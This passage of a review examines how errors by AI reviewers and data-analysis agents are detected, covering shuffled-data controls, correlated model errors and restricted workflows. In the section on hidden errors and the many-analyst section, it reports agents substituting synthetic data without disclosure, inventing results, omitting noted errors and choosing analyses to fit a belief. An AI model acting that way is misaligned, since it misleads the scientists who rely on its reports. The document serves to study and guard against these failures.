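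A high detection rate can also come with many comments to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 71 errors, or about seven comments per error caught. Some of the other comments may have pointed to real problems in the original papers, but a person would have to check them all. When Nguyen and colleagues opened a version of OpenAIReview running on Claude Opus 4.6 to the public, users gave its comments 407 positive votes and 283 negative ones. False alarms accounted for 38.5% of the negative votes.

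### Real errors that AI checkers have found

AI checkers have also found errors that nobody planted. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi and colleagues ran a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI papers. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. That is far higher than o3's 6.1% on SPOT, but SPOT gave credit only for errors already on its list, whereas these experts judged whether each reported mistake was genuine.

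Google offered PAT to authors before they submitted papers to the computer science conferences STOC and ICML. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 manuscripts. Among the authors who answered a survey, 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said it had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. One team had missed "an embarrassingly simple bug" for months and had to change seven or eight pages. The 857 survey responses may overrepresent satisfied users, and only 56% of respondents at STOC and 65% at ICML considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual. But an author who can check a warning in minutes may still accept several false alarms to find one such bug.

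These successes mostly involve proofs and claims that a reader can check within the paper. An AI reviewer that receives only a gene-expression paper cannot tell whether a join dropped genes from the count table.

### What hides an error from a reviewer

A polished report can hide an error by leaving out the step that caused it. Luo and colleagues gave an AI research system data in which they had randomly changed 20% or 30% of the labels, so no sound model could score much above 80% or 70% on them. The system reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or created its own, and its papers sometimes did not mention this. In one run, another system wrote in its log that synthetic data would make prototyping faster, but did not disclose in its paper that it had substituted synthetic data.

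Omissions were also the hardest errors in Litvak's test. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions, such as removing the researchers' statement that they had reported all their measures. A missing background set in an enrichment analysis is the same kind of omission. It is less clear that good writing itself makes reviewers careless, because none of these tests compared polished and rough versions of the same report.

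Experimental evidence suggests that reviewers check a paper less closely when its result is welcome. In *Testing for the presence of positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers at two orthopedic journals one of two versions of an invented trial. Both versions had identical methods and the same five planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors when the trial reported a benefit and 0.85 when it reported no difference. In biology, a result that matches a known pathway could have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test whether agreement with earlier research affects scrutiny.

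The volume of code limits what people can check. At 300 lines an hour, reading the 42,000 lines that Kosmos executes in an average run would take 140 hours. Volume isn't the whole explanation, because the medical reviewers missed most of the errors in single manuscripts with no code, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when it had more to read. The reviewer also has to look at the right part. For example, Skepthical has a module that recalculates numbers in a paper, and Zubeldia and colleagues found that the errors this module missed were in statements it had never selected to check.

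Checks can also fail because nobody uses them, as with the quality-control images that CopilotJ produced but never opened. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code could download cited papers to verify claims about them but never did, according to its logs. It found 26.7% of the citation errors, while Skepthical, which has to retrieve the papers, found 46.7%. The two systems also differ in other ways, and requiring retrieval gave no advantage on the machine-learning papers, whose literature the models seemed to know better. *ProReviewer* reports a related problem, in which the AI reviewer noted an error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

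Of these four explanations, missing information and unused checks have the most direct evidence for AI systems. The evidence on welcome results comes from human reviewers in medicine, and nearly all tests of AI reviewers were done outside biology.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

A second reviewer should help a great deal if the two reviewers miss errors for different reasons. Suppose each catches half of all errors. If their misses are independent, both miss a given error 25% of the time, so together they catch 75%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still catch only 50%.

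Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Let *r* be the correlation between the two reviewers' results, where 0 means that they overlap only as much as chance would produce and 1 means that they catch exactly the same errors. If each catches a share *c*, the share that both miss is

(1 − *c*)² + *r* × *c*(1 − *c*).

Zubeldia and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.2 to 0.54 among six AI reviewing systems on the astrophysics papers. The table applies those values to two reviewers who each catch half the errors, when 30% of the analyses are wrong to begin with.

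| Correlation | Errors the pair catches | Wrong share of accepted analyses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 9.7% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 11.4% |
| 0.54 | 61.5% | 14.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 17.6% |

Adding reviewers helps less and less if there are some errors that none of them can detect. In Litvak's test, the 11 systems in the main ranking each caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all 11 missing a particular error would have been about 0.015%, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. They actually found 93 of the 100, still substantially more than the 71 found by the best single system. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

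Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with six models in OpenAIReview. If the models had missed errors independently of one another, their individual detection rates imply that together they would have caught over 99% of the planted errors, but they caught 83.3%. Part of the shortfall may be because some of the planted errors that all six models missed were not really errors. When the researchers examined 40 of the planted errors by hand, they judged two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous.

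Shared mistakes do more damage when people treat agreement between models as confirmation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model chose the right answer for 98.4% of the questions. Weak models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but a user who saw most of the models agree would have had no way to tell when the majority was wrong.

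Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. On one set of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both failed, although no public information linked the two models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found confident errors that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models, but it compared them on only 46 science questions, too few to establish a rate.

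These measurements come from exam questions, where two models can make the same mistake by choosing the same wrong option. In a biological analysis, two models could make the same mistake by following the same common practice. In the eye-record study, for example, both the agent and the published analysis treated two eyes of one patient as independent. Ang and colleagues argue more generally that agreement among agents does not replace independent biological validation.

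Reviewers that work in different ways may miss fewer of the same errors. Skepthical caught 80.0% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers and Claude Code caught 91.1%, and the correlation between their results was only about 0.04. Together they would have caught about 98%. Both used Claude Opus 4.7, but Skepthical ran a fixed series of checks with several other models, while Claude Code wrote its own scripts as it read.

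## Checks that use data with a known answer

An analysis of new data is hard to judge because nobody knows the right result. Reviewers can test the analysis by running it on data with a known answer. A negative control contains no effect, so any effect the analysis finds there is false. A positive control contains a known effect, which a correct analysis must recover. Laboratory scientists routinely use both, for example by running a DNA test on pure water and on a sample that contains the target sequence.

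### What an agent reports about shuffled data

Shuffling real data is the easiest way to make a negative control. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (April 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex this way in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They gave the agent a table and a yes-or-no question, such as whether smaller classes go with better school results, and asked for a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For the negative control, they shuffled each column separately, which breaks every link between the columns but keeps each column's values.

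They also made five changes that should not affect a careful analyst's answer. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with labels such as "feature1", swapped the names among the columns, or told the agent that the answer was probably yes or probably no. With each change, the agent analyzed the real data 20 times and the shuffled data 20 times, for 200 runs per dataset. Swapping column names could do more harm than the other changes, since anyone who trusted the headings would analyze the wrong variable. But the type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in scores on every dataset.

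The first check, called the Yes check, asks whether the agent's mean score on the real data is reliably above 50. It resamples the 100 scores 10,000 times, and the dataset passes if fewer than 5% of the resampled means are 50 or lower. The second, the Overlap check, compares the scores on real and shuffled data using the overlap coefficient,

OVL = ∫ min(*f*_alt(*x*), *f*_null(*x*)) d*x*,

where *f*_alt is the distribution of scores on the real data and *f*_null the distribution on the shuffled data. It is 0 if the two never overlap and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passes if the coefficient is below 0.2. For two bell curves of equal width, that means averages at least 2.6 standard deviations apart.

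Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the first. Four of them show the range.

| Question | Mean score, shuffled data | Mean score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do smaller classes go with better results? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
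| Does children's copying of others vary by culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

The mean scores for mortgages and class size are nearly the same, but the class-size scores varied more and often fell within the range of scores the agent gave to noise. Failing both checks does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake, because the correct answer for that dataset may be no. At least one run on each of the 11 datasets gave a yes, which is a danger because a user normally sees a single run.

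When the agent gave a strong yes on shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking a second agent about confidence did not help much. It read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a higher score, but its estimates correlated only moderately with the true figures on real data (0.34) and weakly on shuffled data (0.18).

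Two hundred runs per dataset may be practical for small tables, but they would take 1,360 hours of agent time at 6.8 hours per run, the average for a BixBench3 attempt. Fewer runs are often enough. The classification settled within 5 to 10 runs for eight of the 11 datasets, though the mortgage question needed nearly 100. None of the datasets contains omics data, and those closest to biology cover subjects such as tooth loss in primates and nut-cracking by chimpanzees.

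Scrambling column names can matter more when a model has background knowledge about them. *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes corrections to a simple statistical model. On a biochemical dataset, the combined model explained 65% of the variation with the true column names, 57% with anonymous names and 49% with swapped ones. With swapped names, the system also gave biochemical explanations for the wrong variables. Its accuracy on shuffled data stayed at chance, so the shuffling test alone would not have revealed this problem.

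### False positives and missed effects in newer agents

An agent can pass every negative control by never reporting an effect, even a real one. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured this trade-off in November 2026 with simulated financial data. Each agent received 700 months of returns and eight possible predictors, and had to say whether its forecasting model would beat the historical average. No predictor had any effect in 110 datasets, while in another 80 one predictor explained 1% of the variation.

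The agents first applied their own standard of evidence. Liu then added one sentence telling them to claim success only if they would reject the null hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, accounting for every model they had tried.

| Agent | False positives, own standard | False positives, 5% rule | Effects found, own standard | Effects found, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
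| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

A conventional statistical test gave 8% false positives and found 56% of the real effects. With the added sentence, GPT-6.1 Sol gave no false positives on the negative controls but found only 6% of the real effects. These rates may not carry over to biology, where effects are often stronger and the data have a different structure.

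The user's expectations also changed the results. In a separate experiment on datasets with and without a real effect, Liu told the agents that earlier research either supported or contradicted the hypothesis. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed success in 61% of the datasets when told that the research supported it and 32% when told that the research contradicted it. A biologist who mentions a favorite hypothesis in the prompt could influence the agent similarly, so a negative control should use the same prompt as the real analysis.

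A few negative controls cannot establish a low error rate. An agent with a true false-positive rate of 5% would get through 20 of them without a mistake 36% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would require 59 controls with no false positives.

Rerunning only the agent's final script on shuffled data takes much less compute, but it tests less. If the agent tried ten models and kept the one that gave a significant result, the script contains only that model. It may produce false positives in the expected 5% of shuffled datasets, even though repeating the full search would produce them far more often.

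### Why the unit shuffled matters

A negative control has to remove the effect under study but keep everything else that could mislead the analysis. In single-cell data, this means shuffling the condition labels between donors, so that all of a donor's cells get the same label.

In the earlier example, each donor contributes 500 cells, cells from the same donor have a correlation of 0.05, and the treatment does not affect the gene. If an analyst shuffles the "treated" and "control" labels between donors, each donor's cells stay together, so the shuffled groups still differ because they contain different people. A test that treats the cells as independent will then report a difference about 70% of the time, which exposes the pseudoreplication. If the analyst instead shuffles the labels between cells, both groups contain cells from every donor and the differences between people cancel out.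 The same faulty test then gives false positives only about 5% of the time and appears sound.

Shuffling each column of a table separately has the same weakness when each row is a cell. An agent that made this mistake could find hundreds of genes in the real data and almost none in the shuffled data. It would then pass both of Rewolinski and colleagues' checks even though its conclusion was false.

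Researchers have used donor-level shuffling mainly to test statistical methods written by people. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* used random groups of simulated samples, and *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq* permuted the patient identifiers in the Alzheimer's data 100 times.

The right shuffle also depends on the experimental design. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes that analysts may have to shuffle labels within blocks, such as batches. In the airway study, each donor supplied both treated and untreated cells, so the analyst should swap labels only within a donor. Four donors allow only 16 arrangements. Three treated and three untreated donors, if unpaired, allow 20, but none removes the treatment effect completely. Two reproduce the original grouping, and the other 18 put two treated donors in one group and one in the other,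 which leaves a third of the effect. If there are enough untreated donors, splitting only them into two false groups avoids this remaining effect.

For predictive models, it matters when the labels are shuffled. In the earlier example of data leakage, choosing 20 genes using all 50 patients gave about 97% accuracy on random labels. An analyst who shuffles the labels before choosing the genes will see this high accuracy and know that something is wrong. Shuffling them after choosing the genes would hide the leak.

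Shuffling the condition labels cannot reveal that a treatment coincides with a batch, because the shuffled labels no longer coincide with the batch. The analyst has to compare the original labels with the processing records to find this problem.

### Random gene lists

An analyst can test the background set of an enrichment analysis by running the analysis on random gene lists of the same length as the real one, drawn from the genes expressed in the tissue. These lists have no biological meaning, so few pathways should pass the significance threshold.

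In the earlier example, 10 pathway genes in a list of 500 were enough for significance against the whole genome. A random list of 500 expressed genes contains at least 10 pathway genes about 40% of the time, so testing random lists would show that the background is wrong. With the correct background, the pathway would be significant in fewer than 5% of random lists.

The analyst can run hundreds of such lists in minutes because only the last step of the pipeline needs rerunning. The simulations by Bora and colleagues applied the same principle to analyses designed by people. The check works only if the lists come from the right genes. If an agent draws them from the whole genome, they match the wrong background and the results look normal. The check also cannot find mistakes made before the gene list was produced, such as a reversed comparison or a join that dropped genes.

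### Effects that the analysis must recover

Tests on shuffled data can't detect a reversed comparison, because shuffled data contain no real effect whose direction could be checked. A positive control can detect it. For example, if researchers deleted a gene in the treated cells, the analysis should show that the gene's RNA fell. If it shows a rise, the groups are probably swapped. The analyst also needs to know how the gene was deleted, because some small edits disable a gene's protein but leave much of its RNA.

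The airway study has a similar control that doesn't involve a deleted gene. Glucocorticoids raise the activity of several genes, including *PER1* and *DUSP1*, so the analyst should check that these two have positive values, not just that they are on the list of significant genes.

Researchers can also build a known effect into the samples. The External RNA Controls Consortium developed a set of 92 artificial RNAs that laboratories add in known amounts before sequencing. The set comes in two mixtures, and some of the RNAs are four times as concentrated in the first as in the second. If the treated samples get the first mixture and the controls get the second, those RNAs should show a fourfold rise. If the analysis reverses the comparison, they will appear to fall to a quarter. If it uses natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms, the log fold change will be 1.39 instead of 2.

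Added RNAs cannot show whether the cells came from the right patient or whether the analyst counted each cell as a separate person. An agent that downloads an old dataset can use them only if the laboratory added them at the start of the experiment.

The Genome in a Bottle project provides sequencing data from well-studied people and lists of their DNA variants that experts have agreed on. An agent's pipeline should find most of the listed variants. If it shifts coordinates by one base or compares against the wrong genome version, almost none of its variants will match the list. The lists are least complete in repetitive parts of the genome, so a good score is weak evidence of accuracy there.

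Reference datasets with known answers are standard for testing software that people write, but developers of agents have been slower to use them. Corpas and colleagues assessed four genomics agents in July 2026 and found that two, CellAtria and AutoBA, still lacked adequate published tests on public reference datasets. They warn that developers may tune their systems to the public answers, and recommend keeping some data secret and replacing it from time to time.

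Simulated data are the positive control that researchers have used most with agents, as in GeneBench-Pro. Known biology in real data can serve the same purpose, but a model may remember the answer from its training. In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to propose features of DNA that might explain a measurement. The test data showed where Polycomb, a group of proteins that silence genes, first leaves its mark on DNA after a drug has removed the mark. The system found the established answer, which is regions rich in the letter pair CG. To address the problem of memory, they ran the test again without telling the language model that the data concerned Polycomb, and the system found the same answer.

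### Changing the input in a known way

Metamorphic testing can check a program without knowing the correct answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should affect the output predictably, then compares the two outputs. For example, a program that finds the shortest route between two points should give the same distance in both directions.

*An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2009) reports a real fault found this way in GNLab, which simulates how genes switch one another on and off. Adding a connection of strength zero between two genes should change nothing, but it changed the target gene's activity because the formula that converted strengths into the simulation's settings still allowed a weak influence at zero.

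Giannoulatou, Park and colleagues (2014) later checked nine such expectations on the aligners BWA, Bowtie and Bowtie2, in *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard*. Reordering the reads unexpectedly changed the alignments from BWA, one of the most widely used aligners, and the number of genetic variants found afterwards. When a read fitted several places equally well, BWA chose one at random, but it used the same sequence of random numbers on every run. Repeating the analysis therefore gave identical results, and only reordering the reads revealed that some alignments were arbitrary.

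A failed test can also mean that the tester's expectation was wrong. All three aligners failed the tests in which Giannoulatou and colleagues lengthened the reads by 20 bases or reversed the direction of each pair. The researchers concluded that a good aligner did not need to pass these tests.

An analyst could use similar tests on the scripts that agents write:

- Renaming the groups from "treated" and "untreated" to "drug" and "control" should leave the results unchanged. If the software chooses its reference group alphabetically, every sign will flip.
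- Adding an exact copy of every cell should not make a result more significant. A test on donor averages gives the same answer, while a test on cells may move from *p* = 0.13 to 0.03.
- Adding genes that the tissue does not express to the annotation should not change which pathways are enriched. With a whole-genome background, it will.

These tests should run the agent's saved script on both versions of the data. If the agent starts over, it may choose a different method, and the tester cannot tell whether a difference in the results came from the data or the method. The tests will still miss an error if the script's output responds correctly to each change in the data. For example, reordering the variants will not reveal that a script reads every position one base too far along.

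Nearly all the evidence for metamorphic testing comes from software written by people, although Rewolinski and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent when they renamed columns. Language models can now do some of the testing themselves. In *BioTester*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write a second version of a function from its documentation and compare the two versions' outputs. This is differential testing, a related method that compares two programs instead of two inputs. It detected 2,072 of 2,441 faults they had planted in bioinformatics code.

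BioTester flagged 777 functions in 142 of the 194 published tools it was run on, but only 80 of the functions were likely to contain real defects. One had a sign error in its calculation of the third corner of an equilateral triangle. Its developers had tested it only with corners at a height of zero, where the error makes no difference. A metamorphic test would have caught the error, because moving two corners up should move the third up by the same amount, and the faulty function moved it down.

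### Samples that do not match their labels

Another test with a known answer compares the activity of sex-specific genes with the recorded sex. Toker and colleagues used it to find mislabeled samples, and it could be even more useful for catching an agent's own mistakes, such as attaching the sample sheet to the count table in the wrong order. With ten women and ten men, a random order would match the recorded sex of all 20 samples about once in 185,000 attempts.

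The check is much weaker for a single swap, which it can detect only if the two samples differ in sex. If a share *f* of the samples comes from women, the probability of this for a random swap is about 2*f*(1 − *f*). That is 50% in a balanced study, 18% if nine samples in ten come from women, and zero in a study of ovarian cancer. Comparing DNA variants can find swaps between people of the same sex, but only if there are several samples from each person or a separate genetic record. Some mismatches also have a biological cause, since tumors can lose the Y chromosome or stop expressing *XIST*.

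The checks cover different faults, and most have a longer record with human work than with agents.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns shuffled separately | Conclusions drawn from noise | Pseudoreplication, reversed comparisons | Agents, but not on omics data |
| Labels shuffled between donors | Pseudoreplication | Reversed comparisons, confounded batches | Methods written by people |
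| Random lists of expressed genes | Wrong background set | Faults before the gene list | Analyses designed by people |
| Simulated effects | Missed or distorted effects | Problems left out of the simulation | Agents and methods written by people |
| Added RNAs | Wrong direction or scale | Swapped patients, pseudoreplication | Mostly pipelines written by people |
| Reference genomes | Shifted coordinates, missed variants | Errors in difficult regions | Mostly pipelines written by people |
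| Metamorphic tests | Results that depend on order or names | Faults that respond correctly to the change | Mostly software written by people |
| Sex-specific genes | Scrambled sample order, some swaps | Swaps within one sex | Datasets labeled by people |

### Agents that try to refute a hypothesis

Some agent systems build statistical error control into the analysis. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, which starts from a hypothesis such as "the gene *ZAP70* regulates the production of interleukin-2", an immune signal. One agent proposes a test that should find nothing if the hypothesis is false. This agent sees only the names and descriptions of the available data, so promising numbers cannot influence its choice of test. A second agent carries out the test and reports a p-value.

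Running test after test until one succeeds would normally produce many false positives. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value,

*e* = κ*p*^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

If there is no effect and the p-value is valid, *e* averages at most 1. The system multiplies the e-values from successive tests and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted rate of false positives. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 10 no more than a tenth of the time, so with α = 0.1 the system can stop after any test without exceeding the permitted rate.

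The published *ZAP70* example fits κ = 0.5, which makes *e* equal to 0.5/√*p*. The first test found nothing (*p* = 1), so *e* was 0.5. The second gave *p* = 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth gave *p* = 0.00047. The final product was 30.78, well above the threshold of 10. (This is half of what the three p-values give, so the system seems to have counted the failed test as *p* = 1.)

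Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's false positives by shuffling the columns of the data. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a permitted false-positive rate of 10%, POPPER accepted 8.2% and 8.5% of false hypotheses in two sets about immune genes, and 10.3% in a set covering six fields. It accepted 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. When the researchers replaced e-values with Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, the false-positive rates rose to between 17% and 31%. Nine computational biologists who attempted one of the immune-gene sets had error rates similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long.

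The guarantee holds only if the agents choose relevant tests and calculate valid p-values. With the weaker model Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. Even the version with Sonnet accepted 34% when it ran without a component that rejects irrelevant tests. Misinterpreted p-values caused 36% of the failures that the team analyzed, more than any other cause.

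Pseudoreplication would defeat the method. If an agent treated cells as independent and obtained *p* = 0.000001, the e-value would be 500, and the system would accept the hypothesis after one test. Shuffling columns may not reveal this error, for the same reason that shuffling cells does not. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) notes that POPPER has worked only with existing databases, and argues that agents should also design new experiments that could prove a claim wrong.

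Newer systems give the agent less freedom over the statistics. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025), the harness chooses the test, calculates the p-value and keeps a running budget for false discoveries. Each test uses part of the budget, and each discovery restores some of it. In one illustration, a result with *p* = 0.048 fails because the threshold at that point is about 0.0025. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, about 1% of the reported discoveries were false, compared with 41% when every test used the usual 5% threshold. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an agent that must fix its test and baseline before it collects any data on a hypothesis. The agent combines the results with e-values, as POPPER does, but it studies the behavior of AI models rather than biology.

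A third approach is to train agents to choose better tests. *Fisher-R1* (2026) presents a model trained to do this and 425 problems on real scientific data for which experts have verified the method, p-value and conclusion. In its opening example, GPT-5.4 identifies outliers in the data but still fits an ordinary regression, and reports an effect that does not exist. An error budget would not have prevented this, because the p-value was wrong before any correction. A harness that fixes the test in advance has the same weakness if its designer chose the wrong unit of analysis, such as cells instead of donors. Its p-values will then be invalid even if it tracks the error budget correctly.

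## Checks that repeat, constrain or trace the analysis

A control requires data with a known answer. Researchers who have only their new data can still repeat the analysis, restrict what the agent may do, or record which code and decisions led to each claim.

### Many agents on one dataset

Repeating an analysis shows how much its result depends on the analyst's choices. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three datasets from outside biology, each with a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. One hypothesis was that soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder 480B, completed 4,946 runs. An AI auditor read the full log of each run and rejected a third of them, for example because the agent had invented results or estimated the wrong quantity. Results still differed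 across the remaining 3,303 runs, and on a question about television news and political views, even the direction of the effect varied.

The prompt strongly affected whether an analysis supported the hypothesis. Its five versions ranged from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged the agent to search for a supporting result. The share of supporting analyses differed between those two versions by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive prompt and 23% of those with the neutral one, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference.

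A second experiment included a biological question, whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told some agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to believe in the link and others to doubt it, and asked all of them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The believers reported larger effects than the doubters. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, but the gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose a model to report.

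An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 individual reports across this question and three others, and most human reviewers agreed with it in 31 of the 40 cases they checked. Each of the 100 models may be defensible, but picking one because it fits a belief is an error, and a reader who sees only the final report cannot detect it.

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that agents might run on the same data. If *t*₀ is the reported result and *T* the result of a randomly chosen analysis, then

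*m* = 2 × min{P(*T* ≤ *t*₀), P(*T* ≥ *t*₀)}.

A small *m* means that few analyses gave a result as extreme. Estimating *m* for one question cost about $100 in agent runs.

An unusual result can still be the right one. Suppose 98 of 100 agents treat cells as independent and find a strong effect, while the other two correctly compare donor averages and find almost nothing. Those two have the weakest results, so their *m* values are 0.02 and 0.04 and both look suspicious, while a false positive from the middle of the other 98 looks typical.

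### Consensus and independent reanalysis

Some discovery systems combine repeated runs into a consensus. Robin can launch ten runs of its data analysis agent, Finch, and merge their findings. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used eight runs to find which genes a drug switched on or off in cells from the back of the eye, and reported the genes that more than half of the runs agreed on.

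Requiring at least five of the eight runs to list a gene removes most one-off mistakes. If each run had an independent 20% chance of wrongly listing a particular gene, at least five would list it only about 1% of the time. But a person aligned the reads before Finch began, so a wrong genome version or annotation at that stage would have affected all eight runs and could have led them to list the same wrong genes. The model can also make the same mistake in every run, as when repeated runs on the eye records dropped the same 184 eyes.

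OmicsBench gives broader evidence that stable results can be wrong. Shaked and Nagisetty ran every task three times and found that a model's scores on a task varied little, although average scores were only 0.43 to 0.57. A model can therefore perform consistently without performing well, though similar scores don't prove that its answers were the same.

Robin also provides a rare comparison with a human reanalysis. Finch calculated that the drug ripasudil raised the cells' uptake of particles 7.5-fold, while a scientist who analyzed the same data calculated a 1.75-fold increase. The two agreed on the direction, but the size of the effect could matter a great deal to a laboratory deciding whether to develop the drug. The scientist followed a similar procedure with one extra step, subtracting background signal. Ghareeb and colleagues describe that signal as minimal, so it probably doesn't explain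 a fourfold difference, and they give no other reason in the main text. The ten-run consensus was meant to handle this kind of analysis, in which the result depends on where the analyst draws the boundary between cells and debris.

Having another person repeat the analysis with different software is more likely to expose an error that the agent makes repeatedly than running the same agent again. Different software would probably have revealed the swapped signs in Geoffrey Chang's protein structures. Starting again from the raw reads, as the critics of the cancer microbiome study did, can also expose a faulty count table. But a second analyst who also treats cells as independent will get the same false result. Reanalysing the same files also cannot add information that the laboratory did not record.

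### Established tools and tested modules

Limiting agents to established software didn't noticeably improve accuracy in the largest comparison in biology, though it should prevent some mistakes. In September 2026, Qiu, Lyra and Goecks, in *Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy*, gave agents 160 tasks to complete either with their own code or through Galaxy, a web platform with thousands of analysis tools. They tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and the Sol and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) in the same harness. Each model attempted every task three times with each method, for 3,840 attempts in all.

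| Benchmark | Tasks | Accuracy with Galaxy | Accuracy with own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkflowBench | 10 | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| CompBioBench | 100 | 87.0% | 86.7% |

The averages, weighted by the number of tasks, are 87.9% and 87.4%. The largest difference is about four of 120 attempts, on WorkflowBench, which the Galaxy team built from Galaxy's own workflows. The tasks were much shorter than those in BixBench3 or OmicsBench, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when an early choice affects many later steps.

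Galaxy did not fully restrict the agents either. In about 30% to 40% of tasks, they wrote small tools inside the platform because the existing ones were not sufficient. Many wrong answers had causes that no set of tools would remove. In one task, agents had to find the odd one out among ten sequence files, and most did not think of a useful analysis to run.

Fixed workflows can still make errors easier to find. Galaxy keeps a history of the tools and settings in an analysis, which a biologist can read faster than thousands of lines of new code. A laboratory can also check a workflow once and use it many times. It could, for example, set the workflow to stop with an error message if an enrichment analysis has no background set or a single-cell comparison has no donor column, so that neither omission goes unnoticed. But any fault left in the workflow will affect every study that uses it. Qiu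 and colleagues consider Galaxy's interface very useful for validating an agent's work, but they measured only accuracy, not whether people caught more errors.

A stricter system in Earth science had a far larger effect. Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, compared models that wrote unrestricted Python code with models that could only arrange tested modules into a workflow, which a separate program ran. Six models attempted seven tasks on rivers and rainfall, with 168 runs in each condition. On the first attempt, 137 runs with modules succeeded and 8 failed silently. With unrestricted code, 9 succeeded, 27 failed silently and 111 crashed. The stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, succeeded every time with modules.

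That gap probably overstates the benefit of restriction. Success required a result bit-for-bit identical to the reference, and a referee asked whether the test had counted harmless differences as silent failures. The referee also asked whether the models writing free code could call the same modules. If they couldn't, the comparison mixes the benefit of good tools with the benefit of limiting the model's freedom. The same modules may also have produced both the reference and the agents' results, in which case an error in a module would go unnoticed.

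The agents in the Galaxy test were newer and could write their own code with well-documented public packages, which may explain why they did so well without restrictions. Restriction seems to help most when the correct procedure is specialized and hard to work out from public documentation. In the virus searches, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 did far better with gget virus than without it.

### Plans fixed in advance

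A researcher can also constrain the analysis by writing down the method before anyone sees the results. In principle, this prevents an agent from trying many models and reporting the most convenient one.

Fixing only the quantity to estimate does little to make agents' conclusions agree. Bertran and colleagues fixed it in all their runs, and the prompt still changed the conclusions. Miao and colleagues repeated their experiment with the quantity fixed and found similar gaps between agents with opposing beliefs. An agent that must estimate the effect of gut bacteria on body weight can still choose which people to exclude, which other factors to adjust for and how to calculate the uncertainty.

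A more complete plan narrows the range of results. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the original soccer study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result, even though they were free to depart from the method if they saw good reason. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one plan and one dataset.

Someone also has to compare the code with the plan, because in the eye-record study, every completed run that received the researchers' plan still included a variable that the plan had excluded. The plan itself can also be wrong. If it tells the agent to treat individual cells as independent subjects in a statistical test, an agent that follows it exactly will produce the same false positives every time.

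### Retries after an error or a wrong answer

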